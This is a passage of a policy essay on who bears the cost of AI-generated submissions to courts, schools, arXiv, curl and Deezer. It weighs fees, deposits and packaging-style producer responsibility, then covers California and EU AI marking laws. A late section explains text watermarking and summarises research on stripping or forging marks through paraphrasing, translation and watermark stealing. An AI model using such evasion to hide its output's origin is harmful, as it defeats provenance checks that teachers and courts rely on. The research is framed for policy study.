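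Even a correct report can be worthless if somebody else has already sent it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has welcomed corrections to his books for more than fifty years. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) announced that he would not look at any sent after 25 November 2026 until he had published an updated list of known errors. Readers with AI were finding mistakes faster than he could check them, and a random sample suggested that the vast majority were repeats, which take time to check but don't help him. VulnCheck also counted 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger. The marginal external cost of a report therefore depends on how many other people have run a similar tool on the same text, which no sender can know.

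### Papers and songs

The number of papers arXiv receives each month took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris. If the earlier growth rate had continued, the 2026 figure would have been about 24,700, roughly 15,700 fewer. AI may not account for all of the extra papers, but Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, blames the surge mainly on AI tools, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026). Submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to 闻乐 (2026), though that field was booming anyway.

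The 40,363 papers led to almost 9,000 support requests, about 22 for every 100 papers. Many of the weak papers aren't fraudulent. Some have very little content, and others are slices of a single study, divided to get more publications.

Conference submissions have also grown quickly. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 21,575 papers in 2025, up from 15,671 the year before. In January 2026 the detection company GPTZero reported about 100 invented references in some 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted, around 1% of those it checked. Several reviewers had read each of these papers and missed the invented references. Software could find most such references by looking them up, as with invented court decisions. Some reviewers are also using AI to save time. Pangram, whose detector appeared in the sections on courts and schools, estimated that AI had written 21% of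 the reviews for another large conference, ICLR 2026. Reviewing takes less time with AI, but its quality may also fall.

The volumes are even greater in music. According to *Taxing the Slop*, people upload about 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day to Deezer, a French streaming service. These tracks make up 44% of all uploads but get less than 3% of the plays. Total uploads must be about 170,000 tracks a day, and listening to them all, at three minutes each, would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days.

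Deezer uses software to find AI tracks, labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations. Checking one more track costs almost nothing, so although Deezer receives a huge number of them, each is probably less of a burden than each of curl's few hundred reports. The bigger harm may be to other musicians. Streaming services generally divide royalties according to plays, so anyone who uploads AI tracks and has bots play them takes money from everybody else.

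### Who gets shut out

ArXiv now limits each person to two submissions a month, in every field, and rejected papers count toward the limit. A cap suits arXiv's problem quite well because part of the growth in submissions comes from individuals submitting more often. It also restricts honest, productive people, and Gooding (2026) describes a dispute over whether it should apply to everyone. If the cap counts only the person who submits, a ten-member laboratory could still post 20 papers a month, ten times as many as a mathematician working alone.

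Curl has a similar rule, which limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time. A cap would do much less to reduce the number of vulnerability reports it receives, because most people who send one have never contacted the project before.

Identity checks would stop banned users from returning under new names, but many security researchers use pseudonyms, sometimes for good reasons. ArXiv asks newcomers for an endorsement from an established author, which is hard to get outside a university department.

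The cost of AI screening falls along with the cost of writing, but an institution has to decide what to screen for. If curl rejected everything that AI had helped to write, it would lose nearly all its useful reports, including the one about the serious flaw in September. Software that checks whether a reference exists or a crash happens is a better filter, because it tests the claim regardless of who or what wrote it. But it can't yet settle the questions that take curl's maintainers the most time, such as whether a bug matters to anyone's security.

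The remaining defence is to charge for submissions. Many economics and finance journals have long done so, sometimes asking several hundred dollars per paper. In 2026 the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI introduced a fee of $100 per paper, but waived it for papers whose authors had no other submission there. A student would lose the waiver if their supervisor had co-authored another submission. A $100 fee is minor for a well-funded laboratory but can be weeks of income for a researcher in a poor country, so a fair system needs exemptions, and someone has to check who qualifies for them.

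A refundable deposit costs careful researchers less than a flat fee. In the earlier example, AI had lowered the chance of success needed to make a report worth submitting from 20% to 0.2%. A flat fee of $99 would raise it back to 20%, and so would a deposit of about $124 that the project returns if the report is valid. A researcher who is right nine times out of ten would pay $99 per report under the fee, but would lose only about $12 per report on average under the deposit. The deposit would still shut out anyone who doesn't have $124 to spare, even if their report is valid.

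Deposits also give the project a financial interest in rejecting reports, because it decides which deposits to return. Thirty-six of Anthropic's 45 reports to curl described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, and it's unclear whether curl would have returned the deposits for those. Curl has also been raising its threshold for what counts as a low-severity flaw, for sensible reasons, but under a deposit system every such change would earn it money.

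### Charging the sender or the developer

Where a fee or deposit is workable, it has clear advantages over a charge on AI developers. The institution knows who sent the submission, so it doesn't have to trace it to a model. It can keep the money and needs no new law. The sender can also easily prevent extra checking work by running the code or looking up the references first, and usually knows better than anyone how much the submission has been checked.

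A tax on AI use would be poorly targeted by comparison. Suppose the $1 of remaining effort in the example is the price of the tokens used to produce the report. Restoring the old 20% threshold would take a $99 tax, and anyone who used as many tokens to translate a letter or plan a lesson would pay it too. A "slop tax" small enough to be tolerable would hardly reduce the number of bad reports, though it could still raise money for the people who check them.

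The argument for charging senders is strongest for songs and papers, where the sender gets most of the benefit. It is weaker for reports of security flaws. Someone who finds a real flaw helps everyone who uses the software, and a fee might lead them to keep quiet or sell the flaw to an attacker. Charging senders would also be unwise in the courts, where people have a right to be heard.

AI developers sometimes send reports themselves. Anthropic labels its reports, so nobody has to prove where they came from, and it could afford a deposit. Charging it only for reports that turned out to be wrong or exaggerated, rather than a flat fee for every report, would give it a reason to improve its models' judgement of severity, which Stenberg considers one of their main weaknesses.

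### What developers give maintainers

So far AI developers have chosen what to contribute, and much of it is more scanning. In June an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working in some kind of cooperation with OpenAI, finished a week of work on curl's code. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reported that this produced 22 issues, one of which the team was treating as a confirmed vulnerability. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service to those that can keep up with reports of serious flaws, so the projects in most trouble are the least able to use it. Suggested patches help more, and many of Anthropic's reports include one, though Stenberg found that his team usually had to write the fix themselves.

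In March 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others also gave $12.5 million for open-source security through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects. Curl doesn't belong to an umbrella organisation like this. Stenberg would like the companies that build curl into their products to buy support contracts, so that the project could pay more developers to share the work, but he doesn't expect much to change. Under such contracts, the businesses that benefit from secure software would pay for it, whoever found the flaws.

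At the $192,000 a year estimated above, $12.5 million would cover one year of reviewing costs for about 65 projects with curl's workload. Anthropic alone has reported flaws to 680 projects, but they received an average of only seven or eight reports each, so most need far less help than curl.

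## Packaging and electronics: what extended producer responsibility achieved

AI companies' contributions to schools and open-source projects have so far been voluntary. Makers of packaging and electronics were once just as free to choose whether to contribute, and local councils paid to dispose of their products. In 1990 Thomas Lindhqvist proposed, in a report to the Swedish environment ministry, that producers should remain responsible for their products after sale. Germany applied the idea to packaging in 1991, and Austria, France, the Netherlands and Sweden soon followed, according to the Hot or Cool Institute's *Extended Producer Responsibility*. The OECD's *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2016) reports about 400 such schemes, though no American state had one for packaging until 2021.

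Extended producer responsibility (EPR) aims to move the cost of waste from councils to producers and to lead producers to design products that cost less to handle. A scheme can achieve either aim without the other.

### How a scheme runs

Britain's packaging scheme, which sent out its first bills in October 2025, publishes most of its workings. A company must register and pay if its turnover is above £2 million and it supplies more than 50 tonnes of packaging a year. It reports the weight of its packaging by material for each half-year, and environmental regulators check the figures. PackUK, the government body that runs the scheme, estimates what councils spend on collecting and treating each material. Defra's *Introducing Extended Producer Responsibility for Packaging (pEPR)* (2024), the environment department's forecast of the scheme's effects, says the cost model uses data from a sample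 of 49 councils, plus treatment charges and the resale value of recycled material.

The fee itself is a simple division, as PackUK's *Year 1 Extended Producer Responsibility for packaging fees update* explains:

fee per tonne = cost of handling the waste / tonnage that producers report.

PackUK bills each company and pays the money to councils in instalments. Suppose councils spend £400 million a year on plastic packaging and producers report a million tonnes of it. The fee is £400 a tonne. If one large company then finds it reported 50,000 tonnes too many, the fee must rise to £421 for everybody, because the councils' costs haven't changed.

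In most countries producers pay a body of their own, called a producer responsibility organisation, to arrange waste collection and treatment for all its members. France's Citeo, a non-profit, does this for about 28,000 producers of packaging and paper. Running one system is cheaper than running 28,000, but it makes the aim of better product design harder to achieve, as the arithmetic below shows.

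### Who pays for the waste now

EPR has been good at raising money. French producers' fees provided €630 million for local authorities in 2012, according to the OECD. In Britain, PackUK (2026) invoiced £1.46 billion in the first year and forecast £1.56 billion for the second. The forecast includes £28 million for administration, under 2%, and £60 million for bills that companies may not pay. Companies also pay to weigh and report their packaging. Defra forecasts that producers' administrative and regulatory costs will be £534 million over ten years, for a scheme that moves £11.1 billion of costs from councils to producers. That is about 5p for each pound moved, which seems cheap compared with suing.

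The effect on recycling is less certain. The OECD credits EPR with significantly higher recovery of materials from certain kinds of waste, but calls the schemes' performance "highly disparate". It also warns that data are missing and that EPR's effects are hard to separate from those of other causes. Countries that make producers pay have often also set recycling targets and taxed landfill.

Britain's new packaging fees mainly change who pays. Officials expect households and councils to recycle 75% of the packaging covered in 2034, compared with 73% without the reform. Glass would rise from 74% to 79% and plastic from 59% to 62%, while paper would stay at 90%. The gain is small partly because Britain has had a weaker producer scheme since 1997, and because the comparison assumes that other planned recycling reforms go ahead anyway. Forecast costs exceed benefits by £190 million over the ten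 years, with a range from £2.4 billion worse to £1.5 billion better.

Waste has not fallen under EPR either. *EPR Compatible with Planetary Boundaries* (Simon, 2024), a study for the campaign group Break Free From Plastic, found that waste volumes had often grown despite EPR. OECD figures show 586 kg of municipal waste per person in 1990 and 588 kg in 2014. People became much richer over that time, so waste might have grown much more without EPR and other policies, but it's impossible to tell how much of any difference was due to EPR.

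### Why collective fees do little for design

Imagine a shampoo maker that supplies 1,000 tonnes of plastic bottles a year, out of a national total of a million tonnes. A more recyclable bottle would save councils £150,000 a year and cost the company an extra £100,000 to make. Society would gain £50,000. But under the formula above, the councils' saving lowers the fee per tonne for everyone, so the company gets back only its own share of the tonnage:

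saving to the company = 0.001 × £150,000 = £150.

The other £149,850 goes to everyone else who sells plastic packaging, including its rivals. The company would lose almost £100,000 a year by improving its bottle, so it keeps the old one.

Under extended producer responsibility (EPR), a producer saves money by making a bottle lighter. *Testing eco-modulation policy incentives* (Erdmann and Walkowitz, 2025) cites a study by Joltreau of 25 European countries from 1998 to 2015, which found that EPR reduced packaging waste by a small but statistically significant amount. Lighter packaging uses less material, but it can be flimsier and harder to sort, or combine materials that a recycler can't separate.

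Charging by weight also affects the choice between materials. The first-year British fees listed by IGD, a grocery research charity, were £192 a tonne for glass and £423 for plastic. The fee would therefore be nearly 4p for a 200-gram glass bottle and less than 1p for a 20-gram plastic one. The difference is partly justified, because councils have to haul the extra weight, but it gives companies a reason to move away from glass, which recycles well. In November 2026, after complaints from the glass industry, the British government promised to consult on lower fees for easily recycled packaging.

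Under individual responsibility, each producer would pay for the handling of its own products and keep the whole saving from a better design. Someone would have to identify the brand of each discarded item and measure what it costs to treat. This is feasible for washing machines, which are large and clearly branded. Japan requires makers of large appliances to recycle their own brands, though in practice they do it in two groups. But a washing machine may last 15 years, and its maker may be bankrupt by then, so a strict scheme would need to collect money up front. Individual responsibility is harder to apply to packaging, because a sorting plant would have to recognise the brand on every crushed pot.

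### Cheaper fees for better designs

Fee modulation is a compromise in which producers still share one system, but each pays less for designs that are easier to handle and more for those that are harder. In Britain, companies use an official method to rate their own packaging green, amber or red for recyclability, and environmental regulators check the ratings. Business Quarter's *Government confirms new packaging disposal fees* (2026) gives the rates for plastic in 2026–27 as £467 a tonne for green, £505 for amber and £606 for red. The extra money from red packaging pays for the discount on green.

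If the shampoo maker's old bottle is rated red and the new one green, the redesign now saves the company £139,000 a year in fees, more than the £100,000 it costs. Even a modest fee difference can therefore make a redesign worthwhile.

The same difference is tiny compared with the retail price. The fee on a 30-gram bottle is about 1.8p if it is rated red and 1.4p if it is rated green, and the 0.4p gap is 0.2% of the price of a £2 shampoo. No shopper will change brands over that. The producer, however, compares the 0.4p with the extra cost of the better bottle, which is 0.3p in this example. If the better bottle cost an extra 1p, the fee would not make switching worthwhile. Britain plans to raise the red fee from 1.2 times the amber fee to twice the amber fee by 2028–29, which at the current amber rate would add 1.2p to each red bottle.

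Other countries mostly adjust their fees by 5% to 30%, according to Erdmann and Walkowitz, though some French and Portuguese bonuses and penalties reach 100%. EU law also prevents schemes from collecting more than a cost-efficient waste service needs, which limits how far the fees can vary.

France has the longest experience with modulated fees. The *2025 overview of modulation in EPR schemes* (2026), from the French environment agency ADEME, dates the first ones to 2010 and a major strengthening to a law of 2020. For packaging, Citeo gives a bonus for refill packs at least a third lighter than the original and charges a penalty for materials that spoil recycling. For electronics, *Eco-fee modulation*, from the producers' organisation ecosystem, describes premiums and penalties per appliance or per tonne. But there is little hard evidence of what these fees have changed. Resource Recycling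 reported on a webinar at which people involved in the French packaging system said the fees hadn't had the effect they wanted. It was hosted by a campaign group that wants less packaging and more reuse, which is a harder standard to meet than recyclability.

Because data were lacking, Erdmann and Walkowitz ran an experiment. They asked 377 people who work in industry to play a manager choosing a product's weight and environmental design, each on a scale from 1 to 3. Greener designs earned the manager less. The choices had real effects, because the researchers bought carbon certificates according to the designs. A fee based on weight made the products lighter but did not improve their design, which scored 2.01 on average, compared with 2.05 with no fee. Three kinds of modulated fee raised the average design score to between 2.60 and 2.72.

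In one version of the experiment, the lower fee fully covered the extra cost of the greener design. It isn't surprising that people choose the greener product when it costs them nothing extra, and real fee reductions are rarely that large. The modulated fees also raised less revenue, an average of €1.57 to €1.79 per participant, compared with €2.41 under the weight fee. That is a problem unless better designs cut the cost of handling waste by as much, which they may not do if collection lorries still have to make the same rounds.

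Some design changes may also come before the fees. When the British government postponed its scheme by a year, it said producers had already started using less packaging in anticipation. In Packaging Insights' *UK pEPR*, an industry figure also said changes were already planned, but concluded that the modulated fees would confirm those plans without necessarily speeding them up.

### Who pays Britain's fees in the end

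PackUK bills companies, but shoppers probably pay most of the cost. The Scottish Government's *Packaging*, another official assessment, lacked the elasticities needed to calculate how much of the cost companies pass on, so it used market structure. It assumed that a monopoly would pass on 50% and firms in perfect competition 100%, as in the court filings example at the start. Its central estimate, from a review of earlier research, was 85%. At that rate, the average household would pay about £48 a year, within a range of £28 to £56.

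The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2025) estimated that the scheme would add just over 0.5% to food prices if companies passed on the full cost. Some suppliers had already raised their prices in the first half of 2025, months before the first bill. Food is about 11% of what households buy, so the Bank's estimate implies a rise of around 0.06% in overall prices. Parallel Parliament's *Packaging* (2025) records a minister giving Parliament a central estimate of 0.29% for all consumer prices. The two figures are hard to reconcile because food and drink use more packaging for their price than many other goods, and the Bank's seems more plausible.

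Retailers call the scheme a packaging tax. In *Packaging tax to push up prices for consumers*, a British Retail Consortium survey of its leading members, they expected over 80% of the cost to reach shoppers, close to the official figure of 85%. They also wanted a law to stop councils from spending the money on anything other than waste services. In *Extended producer responsibility: what's it for?* (2025), Defra replied that retailers alone decide whether to raise prices, and that English councils must spend the money on waste services or risk losing some of it. Retailers do set their own prices, but a company can raise them without losing many customers when all its large competitors get a similar bill in the same month.

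Passing the fees on to shoppers isn't a failure of the scheme, because households already paid for this waste through their taxes, and it seems fairer for people who buy more packaging to pay more of the cost. Whether households get value for money depends on what councils do with the tax revenue they no longer need for rubbish collection. But poorer households spend a larger share of their income on food, so the new arrangement is probably harder on them than an income tax would be.

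Nearly four in five retailers surveyed said they intended to reduce their packaging. So a producer can pass on most of a fee and still have a reason to avoid it, because a company with cheaper packaging can undercut its competitors or keep the savings.

### Sellers who don't pay

A company abroad that sells through a website and posts its goods directly to customers may never register. Its boxes end up in the same bins, and the companies that did register pay to have them collected. In the plastic example, if producers failed to report 10% of the million tonnes, the fee for companies that reported theirs would rise by 11%, from £400 to £444 a tonne, and they would be competing with sellers who pay nothing. Britain tries to prevent this by making the operators of online marketplaces responsible for packaging from foreign sellers on their sites.

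Nobody knows exactly how much packaging goes unreported. In the first year, PackUK billed producers £63 million less than it needed because it expected late registrants to make up the difference. But companies that had already registered also lowered their reported tonnage, and in February 2026 the government agreed to cover the shortfall. PackUK now limits how late in the year a company can reduce its bill.

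### What the parts would be for AI

The economists Zhang and Zhang (2025) compare AI text to pollution in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*. They model AI as a substitute for human labour in low-quality content but only as an aid to experts in high-quality work. An EPR scheme for AI would need equivalents of the tonnage, councils and recyclable design in the packaging scheme.

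Tokens are the obvious equivalent of tonnes, because developers already count them for billing. Suppose developers sell 1,000 trillion tokens a year in a country, and its courts, schools and software projects spend an extra $1 billion on AI-made work. A fee of $1 per million tokens would cover that. Someone who uses 10,000 tokens to draft a complaint would pay one cent, for a document that may take up $500 of a court's time. The fee could fund the courts, but it would be too small to discourage bad filings.

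A fee by weight makes packaging lighter without making it more recyclable. A fee per token would similarly reward short answers, and might encourage developers to skip checking citations. A model that looks up each citation before giving it to the user needs more tokens than one that doesn't, so its developer would pay more for the safer product.

Most tokens also never reach an institution. British brewers made a similar complaint about bottles sold to pubs, because pubs already pay for their own waste collection. The government agreed that this charged twice for the same waste. Defra's *Government steps in to reduce packaging costs for British businesses and pubs* (2026) sets out an exemption from April 2027 for glass drinks containers that producers sell directly to pubs, saving up to 6p on a bottle of beer. A similar exemption for AI would cover most of the market, since almost everything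 people ask a chatbot for stays with them or goes to someone who wanted it.

Models that anyone can download and run on their own computer are the equivalent of unregistered sellers, because no company counts the tokens they process. Making the websites that host these models responsible, as online marketplaces are, wouldn't help much, because the websites can count downloads but not use.

Courts, schools, journals and software projects would take the place of the councils. Britain's scheme bases payments on a model of what an efficient service costs, not simply on what each council spent, and this feature is worth copying. A school paid this way would receive the same amount whether it bought expensive detection software or redesigned its exams, so it would still have a reason to choose the cheaper option. But councils have accountants and a legal duty to collect waste, while many software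 projects are run by a few volunteers and have no bank account.

The AI equivalent of a recyclable design would be a product whose output takes less work to check or does less damage. Earlier sections gave two examples, a legal drafting tool that verifies its citations and the version of GPT-4 that gave Turkish pupils hints instead of answers. A public body could test products and rate them green, amber or red. It would rate products rather than individual texts, so nobody would have to find out which model wrote a particular filing. With Britain's percentages and the fee of $1 per million tokens, a developer that sells 100 trillion tokens a year would pay $92.5 million for a green product and $120 million for a red one. The developer could spend the $27.5 million difference on citation checking. Marking AI output so that others can recognise it, which some laws already require, could also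 count towards a better rating.

A rating would be harder to trust for a chatbot than for packaging. A bottle is equally recyclable whoever buys it, but a general chatbot can write lawsuits, homework and bug reports, and might deserve a green rating for one and a red rating for another. An update can also change the chatbot overnight. Developers would know roughly what the tests contain, so they could train a model to do well on them without improving it much elsewhere.

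### Where the comparison breaks down

Waste is physical and usually branded. A council can estimate how much of its rubbish is plastic bottles by sorting and weighing the contents of a sample of bins. AI detectors are too unreliable to sort a court's filings in the same way. A collective scheme could charge developers in proportion to their sales, without tracing any document, but it would first need to know how much they should pay in total.

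Another difference is that a bottle becomes waste only because somebody sold it, while a person who drafted a complaint with AI might otherwise have written it by hand and filed it anyway. Packaging has a milder version of this problem. Without that bottle, the shampoo would have come in another container, but that container's maker would have paid for its disposal too.

Even the cost of handling waste is a disputed estimate. According to a June 2026 analysis, the fee of £461 a tonne for cartons made of paper and other layers could be significantly overstated. Better data could settle that dispute, because it is about how much it costs to treat a tonne of cartons. With court filings, people don't even agree on which ones are a cost. A council would be happy to receive no rubbish, but part of a court's job is to hear complaints from people without lawyers, so it would be failing if it received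 none.

EPR fits best where an AI developer itself sends work to others. Anthropic labels the security flaws it reports to software projects, so maintainers can identify its reports and could record the hours they spend on each. If each report took six hours at $80 an hour, the guess used for curl, handling all 5,087 reports on Anthropic's dashboard would cost about $2.4 million. Anthropic could pay that directly, as a producer would under individual responsibility. If it then sent reports with a correct severity rating and a working fix, each would take less time to handle, and Anthropic would keep the whole saving.

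## Marking and detection duties: California's AI Transparency Act and the EU AI Act

A producer responsibility law can make companies do some of the work themselves instead of paying a fee, as Japan does when it requires appliance makers to recycle their own brands. California and the European Union now require something similar of AI companies. The companies pay nothing towards the checking that courts and schools do, but they must mark what their systems produce and give the public a free way to look for the mark. Lawmakers can impose these duties without knowing what an AI-written essay costs a school.

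Both laws are mainly about deception, such as faked videos of politicians, and they fit the costs in earlier sections only in places.

### California's law

California passed its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024. It was due to take effect in January 2026, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it to 2 August 2026. At that point it covered anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly available in California and has more than a million monthly users.

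Each of these companies had to offer a free detection tool. A user uploads a picture, video or sound recording, or gives a link to one, and the tool reports whether that company's system made or altered it. As TechInformed points out, such a tool is narrower than a general AI detector, because it needn't recognise another company's pictures.

The Act also required companies to let users add a visible label, and to include a hidden one recording the company's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. The hidden label had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as was technically feasible.

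Two months later the legislature rewrote these rules in SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), the Act now covers producers of any size, including a hobbyist with a public image generator. A small producer can send users to someone else's tool if that tool complies with the Act. SB 1000 removed the visible label option, and the legislature warns in its findings that contradictory visible and hidden labels damage trust. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) confirms that the free tool and the hidden label remain.

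Further duties start on 1 January 2027. Large online platforms will have to check for hidden labels and show users what the labels contain. Websites that host downloadable models must not knowingly offer one that leaves the labels out. Duties for camera makers start in 2028.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a company that ignored its duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million, a very small sum for a large developer.

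None of these duties applies to text, which is the bigger weakness for courts and schools. An early version of the bill required the detection tool to cover text, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Legislators later removed the word from the duties but left it in the definition of generative AI, according to LexBlog. A chatbot company therefore has to provide a detection tool for the pictures its product generates, but not for the essays and lawsuits users draft with it. Of the organisations in earlier sections, the streaming service Deezer probably gains most, since it already pays for software to find AI-made songs.

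### Article 50 in Europe

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on synthetic text as well as synthetic audio, images and video, and the marks must let people detect that AI was involved. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the article exempts tools that only help with standard editing or leave the user's material substantially unchanged. The duty falls on whoever puts a finished AI system on the market, which may be the company that trained the model or another company that built a product on it.

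Users have much lighter duties. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) gives students who have AI write their homework as an example of personal use, which is exempt. The student doesn't have to disclose that AI wrote the text, but the company behind the chatbot still has to mark it. Organisations must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI text that they publish to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A court filing or a report to a software project would rarely count as a deepfake or as text published to inform the public.

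Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law published nine days earlier, postponed part of it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The marking duty has therefore applied to older chatbots for only a few days, and it's too early to judge how well they comply.

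European fines are much larger than California's. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The EU AI Act leaves the method open, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice with the European Commission's support. By 18 November, 103 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, had signed the part for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers that let anyone download their models, are not among them. A company that doesn't sign must convince regulators that its own methods are good enough.

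According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, the signatories have agreed to add digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark to their output. They may also log what their systems produce. They must give the public a free way to detect this output. At present a fact-checker has to try each company's tool in turn, and a teacher with 30 essays and ten tools would need 300 checks. By 2 February 2027 the signatories must have a shared way to direct a query to the right tool.

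According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the code does not require companies to recognise AI content that has lost its marks, because the experts thought the technology wasn't ready. The firm says the code calls for several kinds of mark because no single kind is sufficient for images, audio, video or "containerised text", which is text inside a file that can carry metadata.

The industry already had much of this in place for pictures. Massin (2026) says in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google has been working with Apple, NVIDIA, OpenAI and others on SynthID, its watermarking technology. What the companies do about ordinary text is much less clear. Companies that sign the code commit to its measures, but a school would need test results before relying on the marks.

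The experts who chaired the European work on marking said their rules were "aligned with" California's, according to the Office of Senator Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). That is broadly true for images, but only the European rules would help a teacher check whether AI wrote an essay.

### Hiding a mark in the choice of words

Software can mark an image by adding metadata to the file or by altering thousands of pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Text that a student copies from a chat window is only a string of characters, so any mark that survives copying has to be in the words themselves.

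Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple way to do this in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Before it picks one, the software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary in half. It then makes the tokens in one half somewhat more likely for that step only. If "deny" and "reject" were equally likely and the software favoured "deny", the model might choose it 75% of the time. After a different token, the software might favour "reject" instead. A reader sees nothing odd because either word fits.

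The detector doesn't need the model, only the key. It goes through the text, works out which half was favoured at each step, and counts how often the chosen token came from that half. Someone who writes without the key will hit the favoured half about 50% of the time. In a text of *n* tokens with *g* favoured ones, the distance from chance is

z = (*g* − *n*/2) / (½√*n*).

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and 130 of them are favoured. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so z is 4.2. An unmarked text would score that high about once in 75,000 times. If the passage has only 20 tokens and 13 are favoured, the share is still 65%, but an unmarked text would have at least that share 13% of the time. The method therefore needs a few paragraphs of text.

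The mark also depends on the model having real choices between words. A model quoting a statute has only one correct next word, and pushing it towards another would make the quotation inaccurate. The mark is therefore weaker in quotations, computer code and probably the standard phrases of a legal complaint than in a history essay.

Where the mark does work, it can produce far fewer false accusations than the AI detectors that schools use now, which infer AI use from style. At a threshold of one false flag in 75,000, a university that checks 100,000 honest essays a year would wrongly flag one or two students, compared with 1,000 at the 1% error rate in the earlier example. The errors would also be mostly random, so the same students wouldn't be flagged repeatedly.

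### Google used its watermark and OpenAI didn't

Google tested a more elaborate version, SynthID-Text, on real users. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and runs them through a knockout tournament, in which the secret key determines the winner of each round. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., *Nature*, 2024) reports a trial on nearly 20 million responses from the Gemini chatbot, some watermarked and some not. Users gave both kinds a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at practically the same rates, which is good evidence that watermarking doesn't make answers noticeably worse. The trial didn't test whether students could remove the watermark.

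OpenAI also developed a text watermark but did not release it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and, according to internal documents, was 99.9% accurate when there was enough text. OpenAI said the method still worked well after light paraphrasing, but that people could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. The company also worried that the watermark would stigmatise people who use AI for help with a language they don't speak well.

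OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate. In an OpenAI survey from 2023, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked its text and a rival didn't. This is a strong argument for a legal duty, because a company that is alone in marking its text loses customers to its rivals, even if every teacher would be better off with all AI text marked. A legal duty removes most of that disadvantage if it actually reaches every company.

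### Getting rid of the mark

Rewording weakens a watermark because it replaces the tokens that carry it. If a student rewrote the 200-token example so that only a third of it still carried the mark, the detector would find about 110 favoured tokens instead of 130. An unmarked text would contain at least that many roughly 9% of the time, which is too often for a university to discipline anyone on that evidence.

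The student can use software to do the rewriting. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text* (2023), Krishna and colleagues trained a paraphrasing model whose rewrites of marked text evaded a watermark detector and several ordinary AI detectors. They also found that a developer can detect paraphrases if it keeps a copy of everything its model writes and searches for passages with the same meaning. This method caught 80% to 97% of the paraphrased texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones. But the developer would have to store all its users' conversations, and the European code makes such logs optional.

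Translation can also weaken a watermark. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He et al., 2024) found that having a model answer in one language and then translating the answer into another removed most of the signal. Someone can also forge a mark, which could get an honest student into trouble. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović et al., 2024) showed that an attacker could learn enough about a watermark's rules, for under $50, to fake or remove it more than 80% of the time.

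These experiments are two or three years old. Watermarks may have become harder to remove since then, but the models that reword text have also improved, and many are free.

A free public detector makes evasion even easier, because a cheat can keep editing until the tool finds nothing. California lets companies restrict access to their tools to prevent malicious misuse, but too much restriction would make the tools of little use to the teachers and clerks who need them.

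Marking rules are hardest to apply to downloadable models, because the software usually adds the watermark while it picks each token, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave that step out. The European guidelines apply Article 50 to open-source systems but not to a model on its own, though they encourage its developer to build in marks. California's rule for websites that host models partly addresses this problem for images, but it doesn't cover text, and a user can still switch the labels off after downloading.

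Because of these gaps, a clean result is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 400. If 300 of those came straight from a chatbot that marks its output, and the other 100 were reworded or came from a model that doesn't, the tool flags 300. Of the 700 essays it passes, one in seven is AI-written.

Marks could still deter people. After one professor told students he was checking everything, far less AI writing turned up in his course, though some students may have learned to hide it better. But many people who use AI carelessly won't reword the output, and they may cause more than their share of the work.

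### What institutions would save

A free and reliable detector would save a university what it now pays for one, which was only about 35 cents per student at California State University. It could also shorten misconduct cases. If a clear mark cut an investigation from two hours to half an hour, a school would save $60 per case at the $40 an hour used earlier. The largest saving would come if teachers trusted the marks enough to return to take-home essays, so that schools could stop paying for supervised exams. Teachers are unlikely to do that while a free rewriting tool can remove the mark.

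Courts and software projects would save much less, because most of their work starts after they know where a text came from. A judge who learns that a chatbot drafted a complaint still has to read it and decide whether it states a valid claim. Learning this would hardly surprise a judge in Santa Clara County, where most complaints by people without lawyers now seem to involve AI. Curl's maintainers already assume that AI helped with every report they receive.

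A mark, like a detector's score, doesn't show whether AI was used well or badly. An honest dissertation would carry a mark if its author had asked a chatbot to rewrite some clumsy English, unless the European exemption for editing applied. If judges or examiners began to distrust marked text, those harmed would include people without lawyers and people who speak English as a second language.

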